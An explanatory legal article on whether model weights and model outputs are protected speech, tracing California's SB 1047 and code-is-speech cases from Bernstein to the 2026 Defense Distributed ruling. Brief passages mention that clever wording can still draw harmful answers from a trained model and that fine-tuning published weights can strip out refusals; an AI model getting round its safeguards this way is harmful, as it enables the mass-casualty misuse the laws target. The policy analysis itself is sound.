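# First Amendment challenges to AI safety laws: are model weights speech, and are model outputs speech?

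## What are the two theories, and what law were they aimed at?

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same limit to state legislatures. In recent years, lawmakers in Congress and several states have proposed artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws to keep the most powerful systems from helping someone do things such as build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Some opponents argue that these laws abridge the freedom of speech.

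The First Amendment argument against AI safety laws has two versions. According to the *weights theory*, restricting the distribution of a model's weights (the numbers inside it) restricts speech. According to the *outputs theory*, restricting what a model may produce restricts speech. In June 2024, the law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein distinguished the two theories and rejected both in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They were answering critics of a California bill, SB 1047, which the state senate had passed the month before.

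### Models, weights and outputs

An AI model is software that takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an output, such as an answer, a picture or computer code. In older software, a programmer writes the rules for that computation. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* gives the example of the video game Pong, whose programmers decided the size of the court, the speed of the ball and the movement of the paddles, and wrote those decisions down as rules. A chatbot's developer instead starts with a large network of numbers and feeds it data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers a little at a time so that the network's guesses improve. A network trained on photographs labeled "cat" and "not cat" learns to sort photographs, and one trained on enough text learns to produce text.

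This process produces numbers called *model weights*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a weight as a number inside an AI model that training changes and that plays a part in turning inputs into outputs. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the company Answer.AI and an opponent of the bill, printed the first ten weights of a Llama 3 model from Meta in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). The list begins 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012, −0.0016. Howard pointed out that the numbers do nothing on their own, because ordinary software has to read them and carry out the arithmetic. People write and read that software as *source code*. A machine runs it after it has been translated into *object code*, which hardly anyone can read.

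GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has more than a hundred billion weights, and inspecting them reveals little about what the model will do. Developers can still steer it, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers for helpfulness and danger, and further training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more answers like those that scored well. Salib compares this to teaching good values to an unruly child. Bad answers become rarer, but a user can often still get one by wording a request cleverly.

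People get access to a model in one of two main ways. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send questions through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program queries another. The company can then refuse a request, filter an answer or cut a customer off. The alternative is *open-weight release*, in which the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta did this in July 2024 with a version of Llama 3.1 that has 405 billion weights, by far the most powerful open-weight model at that point, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Altering a model usually means *fine-tuning* it, a further and much cheaper round of training on new data. Fine-tuning can add a skill, but it can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests,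 and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, is one of many defenders of open release. Writing to a federal agency that was considering restrictions, it argued that open models spread power in the market and allow closer study of how they work (CDT 2024). In *Public Interest Comment*, a submission to the same agency from the pro-technology Abundance Institute, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) pointed out that openness comes in degrees. Meta's license forbids uses such as spam, while the French company Mistral publishes models under a license with no specific limits on use.

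### How a court decides a free speech challenge

A US court works through a free speech challenge in a fairly settled order.

1. *Coverage.* Does the First Amendment apply to this activity at all? Plenty of things that people do with words fall outside it, such as agreeing with a competitor to fix prices. Covered speech is a different matter, though a government that can justify itself may lawfully restrict even that.
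2. *Content.* A *content-based* law turns on what someone says. A *content-neutral* law applies whatever anyone says: a limit on loud music at night hits Mozart and punk rock alike. A rule that lets a model explain how to make bubble bath but not how to make a toxin is content-based, because nobody can apply it without reading the answer.
3. *Test.* The answers so far determine how strong the government's justification must be.
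4. *Result.* The court applies the test, and the law stands or falls.

*Strict scrutiny*, the usual test for a content-based law, is the hardest to pass. It requires the law to be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to most content-neutral laws, and to laws on conduct that is sometimes expressive. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. Salib and colleagues give the example of a state that bans outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. Where no covered speech is at stake, courts apply only *rational basis review*, which requires a law to be a reasonable means to a legitimate end and which almost every law passes.

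A challenger can also attack a law in all or most of its applications, through a *facial challenge*, or in one application, through an *as-applied challenge*. For example, a developer bringing an as-applied challenge might accept that a state can regulate models in general but contest an order that stops it from publishing a particular model.

Both theories are primarily claims about coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies. A developer who persuades a judge that weights or outputs are speech can still lose if the law survives scrutiny. The outputs theory has an extra attraction for challengers because a rule about what a model may answer looks content-based almost by definition, so winning on coverage may well lead to strict scrutiny. A ban on publishing weights need not mention any subject or message, so its defenders can argue for intermediate scrutiny.

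### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, SB 1047, in February 2024. "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones, and the bill's main threshold was more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. In *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, Will Rinehart (2024) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25. The leading models therefore fell below the threshold, but their successors probably would not. Rinehart also noted that the spring version covered any model likely to match models above the threshold on standard benchmarks. The senate passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

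In that spring version a developer had a choice. It could certify that it had "reasonably exclud[ed] the possibility" of certain hazardous capabilities, in the words that Salib and colleagues quote from the bill. The capabilities in question were those that could enable:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage;
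- damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other threats of comparable severity.

A developer that could show its model was free of these got a "limited duty exemption". The developer had to certify this, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division.

Before training, a developer that could not certify had to secure the weights against theft, build in a way to shut the model down and write a detailed safety protocol. Before release, it had to test the model and put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model while there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use the hazardous capabilities. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of training for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one.

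Open-weight release was hard to reconcile with these precautions because most of them depend on the developer still controlling the model. A filter on a company's server doesn't affect a copy on someone else's computer, and that person can fine-tune the safeguards away. Yet the bill also required developers to prevent people from causing critical harm with derivative models. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation complained that open-source developers would take on "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". His remark appears in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a case against the bill by the industry group Chamber of Progress. Salib and colleagues agreed that a developer who had published its weights could probably not meet the requirements, so the bill did restrict some open release. But they stressed that it did so only where the developer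 could not certify the model, and that certification required reasonable safety, not perfection.

The bill then changed considerably. At a committee hearing in June, Wiener accepted amendments that removed the limited duty exemption, according to the CalMatters transcript. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that in August he accepted a standard of "reasonable care" and an exemption for anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning an open model. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, said it had been "light-touch, common-sense legislation" from its earliest stages. Rinehart counted ten major revisions and thought the bill's core had survived them all.

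The bill that both chambers of the California Legislature passed at the end of August no longer let developers choose between certifying and taking precautions. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and also exceeded the threshold for operations. Developers of these models had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", defined by a list much like the earlier one, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. Some concessions helped open release. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer still controlled, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. But the duty of care still extended to derivatives, so publishing the weights of a dangerous model remained a legal risk for its developer.

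Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), he said he was concerned about which models the bill covered. The bill never took effect, and no court ruled on it. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53 of 2025, became law and relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents.

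### The two theories and the people who pressed them

Salib and colleagues reconstruct the weights theory as an argument by analogy. SB 1047 made it harder for companies to distribute their models' weights. The theory holds that weights are in some ways like the code of other software, that code is speech, and that forbidding people to distribute weights is therefore censorship. To show that code is speech, critics cite above all the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s over encryption programs. The outputs theory holds that what a model produces is itself protected speech, so a state may not block a model's release on the ground that users could easily get it to give, for example, detailed instructions for making a bioweapon.

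The three professors don't name the critics they are answering, and they call the critics' argument "quite weak". Salib was an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund backed SB 1047, though he and his co-authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. Their summary is worth checking against what the critics wrote.

Much of that writing went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In February 2024, NTIA (2024) asked for public comment on advanced models with widely available weights, as an executive order from President Biden required. Several of the replies raised the First Amendment, though NTIA's questions had not specifically done so.

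Of these, the comment by Chilson and Whitehair comes closest to the weights theory as its opponents describe it. They began with *Bernstein*, in which a federal judge held that source code is protected expression, and took the opinion to mean that object code is protected too, even though it only directs a machine. "Like object code, model weights communicate information to a computer", they wrote, in this case a computer running the software that turns weights into answers. They concluded that people and organizations who want to publish weights "have a protected speech interest in doing so". The argument depends on the comparison with object code, but object code is a translation of something a person wrote, and weights are not.

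Others were more cautious. CDT advised that the government "may need to tailor its policy interventions" on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Mozilla noted that courts have treated source code as expressive and added that "a similar argument could be made" about sharing information on model weights. The law professor G.S. Hans predicted, without endorsing the claim, that AI companies might use *Bernstein* to attack export restrictions on weights. Mozilla's and Hans's comments appear in a footnote to NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of the report from the inquiry. The agency gave the theory one sentence in its list of drawbacks to restricting weights, and cited an essay by Rozenshtein that argues against it. In July 2024 NTIA found too little evidence about the added risks of open weights to justify restricting them at that time, and the free speech question did not decide the outcome.

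The objection in California was more strongly worded but less carefully argued. Chamber of Progress called SB 1047 "a form of unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", by which it meant the creation of code. (A *prior restraint* is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication.) It cited *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* for the claim that the Supreme Court protects programming language. Both are poor authorities for that claim because neither decided whether code is speech. *Reno* concerned indecent material on the internet, and *Brown* concerned the sale of violent video games to minors.

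Rinehart relied on better cases, *Bernstein* and a similar encryption dispute, *Junger v. Daley*, and concluded that much of the bill was "probably illegal under the First Amendment anyway". He also borrowed an argument from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who sees a good though untested case that a company has a First Amendment right to train a large model on lawfully gathered data. When the bill reached the governor, Rinehart (2024), in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, added that "mandating a killswitch inherently involves the First Amendment", but did not explain how. The objections made under the heading "code is speech" were therefore broader than the weights theory. They extended to limits on creating, training and switching off a model, and an argument that publishing weights is speech would not settle whether those limits are constitutional.

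Fewer people argued the outputs theory in the debate over the bill. Chilson and Whitehair argued in one sentence that a requirement to condition models to respond "in certain government-preferred ways" is the kind of content-based restriction that deserves strict scrutiny. They raised this point alongside the interests of other speakers, including developers who build apps on open models and end users who create their own expression with those apps.

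The theory that model outputs are speech appeared mainly in legal scholarship, most of it older than SB 1047. Salib, who rejects the theory, describes it as an emerging consensus and lists its supporters. They agree that the outputs are somebody's speech but disagree about whose. Benjamin Wittes wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT's output is "undeniably speech". Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggest that in many common cases it is the speech of the model's creators, and Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo had earlier said much the same of simpler bots. Cass Sunstein attributes it to the user. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton went furthest, writing in 2016 that they thought nothing in existing law ruled out rights for a sufficiently complex AI itself.

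A law can be open to challenge under one theory but not the other. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, and Congress forbids its developer to publish the weights, which was one of the options on NTIA's list, but does nothing else. The developer could still run the model on its own servers and let it answer every question, including ones about nerve agents. Because the law doesn't restrict outputs, a challenger would have to argue that publishing weights is speech. Now suppose Congress instead allows publication but requires every company that offers the model as an online service to block recipes for nerve agents. Anyone could still post or download the weights, so a challenger would have to argue that the blocked answers are speech. A judge could uphold either law and strike down the other without contradiction. SB 1047 was harder to classify because it restricted the release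 of a model based on what the model might go on to produce or do, so its critics could use both theories against the same clause.

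## Is computer code speech?

The theory that model weights are speech starts from the claim that ordinary software code is speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it is. The leading decisions come from four federal appeals courts, whose rulings bind trial courts only in their own region, or *circuit*. Three of them ruled between 1999 and 2001, in disputes over encryption and DVDs. The fourth ruled in February 2026, in a dispute over 3D-printed guns, and read the older decisions more narrowly than the critics of SB 1047 had.

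### *Bernstein* and the export license

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it in an academic paper and as source code. The US government then treated strong encryption as a munition, and officials told Bernstein that he needed an export license because foreigners would be able to get the code. He sued, and in 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that source code is speech, reasoning that a programming language is not meaningfully different from German or French.

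Patel added that object code is a kind of language, since it carries the content of the source program in translation. Bernstein's case was about source code, so this was an aside that no other court had to follow. Chilson and Whitehair's comparison between object code and model weights still depends on the claim that object code is language.

The government appealed. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein, on narrower grounds than Patel's. Judge Krause (2026) reviews the panel's reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the gun case. The majority held that encryption source code was expressive "as employed by those in the field of cryptography". Source code, unlike object code, is written for other people to read, and the evidence showed that cryptographers used it to state hypotheses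 precisely, test them and review one another's work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses.

The other two opinions in the case anticipated most of the later argument. Judge Bright joined the majority but wrote separately that encryption source code also controls computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that role. Judge Nelson dissented. He thought academics could show source code to one another, but that it was a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

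Because the majority had decided that Snuffle's source code was expression, it could treat the license requirement as a prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license and kept judges from reviewing a refusal, so the panel struck them down on their face, without asking whether the government had a good reason to stop Snuffle in particular.

In September 1999, less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein kept challenging the remaining rules until 2003, when the trial court dismissed his suit because officials were not threatening to enforce them against him. The best-known authority for "code is speech" is therefore not binding on any court. Developers can still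 cite the withdrawn opinion for its reasoning. Krause found it "illuminating", and other judges may borrow from it.

### *Junger* and *Corley*

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, faced the same export rules when he wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate with each other, as programmers do with source code.

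The Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth Circuit panel, which had relied on evidence of what cryptographers did with their code. As Krause points out, the Sixth Circuit found it enough that programmers *could* communicate in source code, so its rule covers source code as a category.

The Sixth Circuit held that Junger's source code was speech, even though source code also performs functions. It held that a judge should consider those functions later, when weighing the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. The court did not decide whether Junger could post his code, but sent the case back for the trial court to apply that test to the rules, which the government had since amended.

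An appeals court ruled on whether computer code is speech in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios scramble the contents of DVDs to prevent copying. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS that unscrambles them, in both source code and object code. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans supplying tools for defeating copy protection. A trial judge ordered Corley to take the program down and to stop linking to copies of it elsewhere.

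On appeal, the Second Circuit in New York asked whom a programmer is communicating with. According to Krause, it distinguished three audiences:

- *A computer.* Sending commands to a machine is communication of a sort, but it is never speech under the First Amendment.
- *A person who uses the program.* This may be speech, if the program conveys something to the user's mind. The Second Circuit had already refused protection, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), to software that told customers when to trade and that its sellers expected them to obey mechanically. A user's click on a button doesn't turn a machine's operation into speech.
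- *Another programmer.* This is speech, in source code or object code, because a skilled reader can learn something from either.

The First Amendment covered Corley's posting of DeCSS because it reached other programmers, but the court still upheld the injunction against him. The court used intermediate scrutiny and found that the copyright act applied to DeCSS because of the program's "capacity to instruct a computer", regardless of what a reader might learn from the code.

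*Corley* is a mixed precedent for anyone who wants to publish software that a government considers dangerous. It extends First Amendment coverage to object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel had declined to do. But it is also the only early appeals decision still in force that decided whether a publisher could release the code, and the court ruled against the publisher.

### The files for 3D-printed guns

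Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes computer files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts. Some are for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing such files for use by the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The ban covers computer-aided design files, and other code or instructions in the form of a digital model, that someone could use to 3D-print a firearm or component.

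The company sued along with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files. The case moved between Texas and New Jersey for years while judges disagreed about which court should hear it. A trial judge in New Jersey dismissed it in 2023, and the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, affirmed the dismissal on February 12, 2026.

The plaintiffs had argued in the trial court that the First Amendment protects all computer code. Krause, writing for a three-judge panel, agreed with the older cases that the Amendment can cover code, but held that a court may not assume it does. Whoever invokes the First Amendment must show that the law burdens a particular use of code that expresses or communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the First Amendment.

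Much of the reasoning disputes *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score. Krause wrote that composing and playing music are always expressive and that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make an inexpressive thing happen "by the very fact of its having been written". That last claim goes too far, because a program does nothing until someone runs it. She borrowed two better examples from the law professor Orin Kerr. Robbing a bank would effectively teach someone how to rob one, and kicking a person in the shins effectively conveys the concept of kicking shins, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do either. By the same logic, a legislature can ban the distribution of ransomware even though a programming student might learn from it, and a manufacturer whose product runs on defective code can't avoid paying for the damage by calling the code speech.

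These examples show that conduct isn't speech merely because it can communicate something. They are less helpful for deciding whether publishing code is speech, because posting a program is closer to handing out a manual than to robbing or kicking someone.

The plaintiffs also made an argument that did not depend on the files being code. They said the files were information and relied on a line in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) in which the Supreme Court described creating and disseminating information as speech. Krause answered that the line was not part of the holding. In *Sorrell*, the Court assumed that the information, records of what doctors prescribed, was a mere commodity, and it struck down the law because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked.

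She found a closer analogy in navigational charts, which convey information but which courts, on her reading, leave outside the First Amendment. Her main authority was *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which the court contrasted an aeronautical chart, a technical tool like a compass, with a book about mushrooms, which is "pure thought and expression". *Winter* is a slightly awkward authority here because the question was whether the book's publisher had to compensate readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after trusting it, not whether a government could stop someone from publishing a chart.

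### What counts as a sign of expression

The Third Circuit told judges to look at the facts and the context. Krause listed five things to consider:

1. the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use it in context, including exactly how its writer or user interacts with it;
3. who is communicating through it and with whom, such as a programmer with another person, or a person with a machine;
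4. what the code is for: performing a function, expressing an idea or some of both;
5. what, if anything, it communicates.

Every item on the list comes from the older cases. The first comes from *Bernstein*'s distinction between the two forms of code, the second from its evidence about working cryptographers, and the third from *Corley*'s discussion of code's audiences. But the Third Circuit did not say how much weight each item carries or how many a publisher needs. It also did not work through an example, because it thought the plaintiffs had supplied no facts on any of the items.

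They failed at the *pleading stage*, before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge ignores bare conclusions, takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true, and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. Krause found two gaps in this complaint.

The plaintiffs had not explained which of their files the statute banned. Their list included plain text files about the National Firearms Act, which the statute doesn't forbid. It also included "files concerning" the Liberator, which could have been anything from printing instructions to a history of the pistol.

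The plaintiffs had also not given the court enough information to tell whether the banned files were expressive. Their complaint listed formats such as .stl and .igs but didn't explain what a file in each format contained or how anyone used it. It distinguished computer-aided design (CAD) files from computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files but didn't identify which formats belonged to which group. People can use either type to build and manipulate a digital model of an object, but only the CAM files were ready to print. The complaint also declared that the files were "an important expression of technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but the court disregarded this as a conclusion.

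When the trial judge dismissed the complaint in 2023, he told the plaintiffs what was missing and gave them permission to amend it. They appealed instead. The company knows what its files contain and could have amended the complaint easily enough, so the plaintiffs presumably refused in order to preserve the broad claim that nobody should have to make such a showing. As a result, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal *with prejudice*, meaning that they can't file the same claim again.

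Both sides in the gun debate have described the outcome in ways that suit them. Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group that had filed a brief supporting New Jersey, overstated the ruling in the title of *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. The court did not decide whether New Jersey may ban expressive files, or whether these files are expressive. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities", which fairly describes how the plaintiffs lost but leaves out the new rule that will apply to every later case about code in the circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) saw good news for technology companies, because the Third Circuit had confirmed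 that code can be speech.

### Before coverage or after it?

The Third and Sixth Circuits agree that a judge should consider what code does, but disagree about when. The company's lawyers call this a dispute about "doctrinal ordering" in their petition asking the Supreme Court to take the case (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). In the Sixth Circuit, the First Amendment covers source code from the outset, and the code's function may then help to justify a restriction. In the Third Circuit, the code's function is a reason to ask for proof of expression before the First Amendment applies.

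Suppose a state bans distributing software for breaking into hospital computers, and a security researcher posts the source code of such a program. In Ohio, the researcher could point to *Junger*, and the state would have to defend its ban under intermediate scrutiny. In New Jersey, the researcher would first have to show that this posting communicated ideas. Someone who had published the code with commentary for colleagues trying to fix the flaw would have a good chance of showing this, while someone selling ready-to-run copies would have very little chance. The state might well win in both places, since protecting hospitals is an important interest, but in New Jersey it may win without having to justify the ban.

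Blackman and Flores argue that courts should consider function at the later stage, as they do with other kinds of dangerous speech. Judges treat threats and incitement as speech even though a threat frightens people and incitement may start a riot, and then ask under what conditions the government may punish the words. Blackman and Flores also object that plaintiffs may need to include something like an expert's technical report in their complaint just to reach First Amendment scrutiny. They add that the Supreme Court has extended First Amendment protection to unfamiliar media before, including films, the internet and video games.

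The best argument on the other side is that software is too widespread for all of it to be speech. Krause observed that code runs cars, search engines, facial recognition systems and home appliances. If all of that code were speech, a state might have to justify a safety standard for brakes the way it justifies a limit on leafleting. But this argument is stronger against the plaintiffs' claim about all code than against *Junger*. A law on how a car's software must perform regulates a machine in operation, and *Corley* already holds that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech. A court could protect people who publish source code without subjecting brake standards to First Amendment review.

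The petition makes the conflict between the circuits seem clearer than it is. Its question for the Supreme Court is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Third Circuit would presumably protect code shown to be communicative; it objected that these plaintiffs had not shown that theirs was. *Junger* is about source code, which people write in order to be read. A digital model of a pistol isn't source code in that sense, and Krause acknowledged that CAD and CAM files may not fit either of the usual categories.

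*Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022) offers some support for a wider consensus. In that case, the D.C. Circuit wrote that every circuit to address the issue had agreed that writing and communicating code is protected speech. But as Blackman and Flores concede, the government had not disputed First Amendment coverage, so the court did not need to decide it. The Third and Sixth Circuits still disagree. The Third Circuit considered and rejected the main analogy in *Junger*, and a programmer who only posts source code now has to prove there that the First Amendment covers it, which courts in the Sixth Circuit take for granted.

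### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10, 2026, and the plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court on August 10. The docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. States often do this when they expect the justices to deny a petition. On September 24 the Court requested a response. New Jersey obtained an extra month and filed its brief opposing review on November 25. As of December 6, 2026, the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

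The request for a response is a modest sign of interest and doesn't commit the Court to anything. A single justice can prompt one, as Edwards (2026) explained in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms.

The case may not be the "optimal vehicle" that Blackman and Flores call it for settling the question about code. The first question in their petition is whether New Jersey's courts should have returned the case to Texas after the appeals court there, the Fifth Circuit, held that the transfer was unlawful. If the justices took the case and agreed with the plaintiffs on that, they could send it back to Texas without addressing code. The complaint also failed partly because it did not identify which files the statute bans. Adopting *Junger*'s rule would not cure that defect, so a justice who wants to decide when code is speech might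 prefer a case in which the code has been described.

### A second gun case tests the list

A case of that kind may be developing in Florida. In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Florida company CTRLPew in a California court over blueprints for untraceable guns. A few days later CTRLPew sued Bonta and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, in federal court in Florida, accusing Bonta of chilling its speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026).

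On February 27, two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, the Florida court denied the company's request for temporary protection in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*. Blackman and Flores report that the judge found the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive", applied the five considerations and concluded that the company had not pleaded enough facts to satisfy them. Florida is in a different circuit, so the judge could have followed *Junger* instead.

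CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on May 1, describes the files in detail, which Defense Distributed had declined to do, and reads in places like a reply to the Third Circuit's list. On their technical nature, it says the models contain only shapes, with no commands for a printer. To make anything, a person needs separate software to generate a new file of machine instructions, and has to choose materials, temperatures and much else. The complaint compares the models to JPG images and calls them "digital sculptures". On use, it says most people open them on a screen, turn them around and look for hidden jokes.

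As an example of a message, CTRLPEW cites the "Joshie Woshie 9", a model of a pistol frame decorated with hearts, a cartoon of Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, and the words "Cereal Number 1", a pun on his views about serial numbers for guns.

This is a much better complaint than the one in New Jersey, though so far it consists only of one side's allegations. Its two claims are also in tension. CTRLPEW claims that California is infringing the right to bear arms as well as free speech, and the right-to-bear-arms claim requires the files to be useful for making guns. One co-plaintiff wants a reinforced model to fix the grip that keeps breaking off his homemade firearm, so he needs the file to produce a working part rather than a sculpture.

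A cartoon of a governor on the pistol frame is plainly speech, but California could answer that its law would apply in the same way to the frame without the cartoon. The Third Circuit asks whether the *burdened use* of the code is expressive, so a court that follows it would probably want evidence about the frame itself. The company's claim that the bare geometry communicates "engineering judgment" is therefore more important to its case than the satire is.

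### What "code is speech" means in law

The slogan "code is speech" is most defensible as a statement of law when it describes one person publishing source code for other people to read. All four appeals courts accept that this can be speech. The Sixth Circuit presumes that it is, the Second Circuit extends this to object code that programmers share with each other, and the Third Circuit requires evidence. None has held that a file is speech just because it is digital, and *Corley* shows that a court can still enjoin a publisher whose code is covered by the First Amendment.

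The slogan "code is speech" is much less reliable for software in operation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that an algorithm may "simply implement" a choice that its human makers find expressive, such as which posts a platform should refuse to carry. PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* reports that on August 5, 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, declined to block parts of a state law on children's feeds because he found no such message in the systems that rank posts in personalized feeds. Both judges looked for a human message behind the program's behavior. A developer who publishes code has an easier case to make because the text itself may show what its author had to say, but only if it has an author and someone can read it.

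## Are model weights speech?

The court decisions about code concerned things that people had written or designed, such as encryption programs and computer models of guns. Training sets an AI model's weights automatically, so a developer who wants to publish them can't rely on those decisions alone. Defenders of open-weight release can argue that weights are a kind of code, that they are information, that people need them to speak and do research, or that publishing them can be an act of protest. A developer could make all four arguments in one lawsuit, but they depend on different facts and protect different people, and a reply that defeats one may not defeat another.

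### Weights as a kind of code

The best version of the code argument draws on the 1996 *Bernstein* ruling, which Chilson and Whitehair rely on. Judge Patel observed that a player piano roll directs the instrument rather than a musician, and that the music on it is "no less protected for being wholly functional". She added that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are also functional, and they are speech. On this view, it doesn't matter that weights only direct a computer. An appeals court added support in *Corley* by protecting object code that programmers share with each other.

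Rozenshtein (2024) gives the fullest reply in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the essay that NTIA cited. He printed the source code for a toy neural network, followed by its weights, a block of decimals. Anyone who knows basic Python programming can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't say what the weights mean, and a real model has billions of them. Rozenshtein concluded that weights serve mainly to make machines act, and that people don't use them to exchange ideas.

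In their conference presentation *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argue that weights are not a medium of human communication, so distributing them is conduct rather than speech. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that someone might steal. This adds little support to their argument, since an unpublished novel can be worth stealing and still be speech.

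Judge Patel's examples are weaker support for treating weights as speech than they first appear. Unlike a piano roll, which carries a tune that somebody composed, weights carry no composition. Their instructions are also not addressed to a person, whereas a recipe tells a cook what to do.

But Rozenshtein overstates how much the courts agree with him. He says they have "wisely avoided repeating" Patel's view that object code is protected expression, a claim that is hard to reconcile with *Corley*. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) is similarly mistaken that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected, though the panel expressed no opinion on it.

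Rozenshtein's test is also stricter than the courts' tests. He would protect code only where its expressive role outweighs its functional one. Krause, the strictest of the appeals judges, excluded code that is "purely functional". A developer who proved some real expressive use of weights might therefore meet her test but fail his.

Experts do learn from weights by taking models apart, but Orin Kerr's answer to a similar claim suggests that this doesn't make weights speech. In a 2000 criticism of *Junger* that Rozenshtein quotes at length, Kerr wrote that someone who has designed a new kind of padlock could write a book about how it works, but a curious friend would learn more by taking one apart. People can learn about anything by examining it, including the padlock and the bank robbery that Krause borrowed from the same article.

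Kerr's argument defeats the claim that weights are speech merely because engineers can study them. But he limited it to cases where the only expression at issue is "information about the act or thing itself", so it doesn't apply to the argument that weights contain information about other things, such as the training texts.

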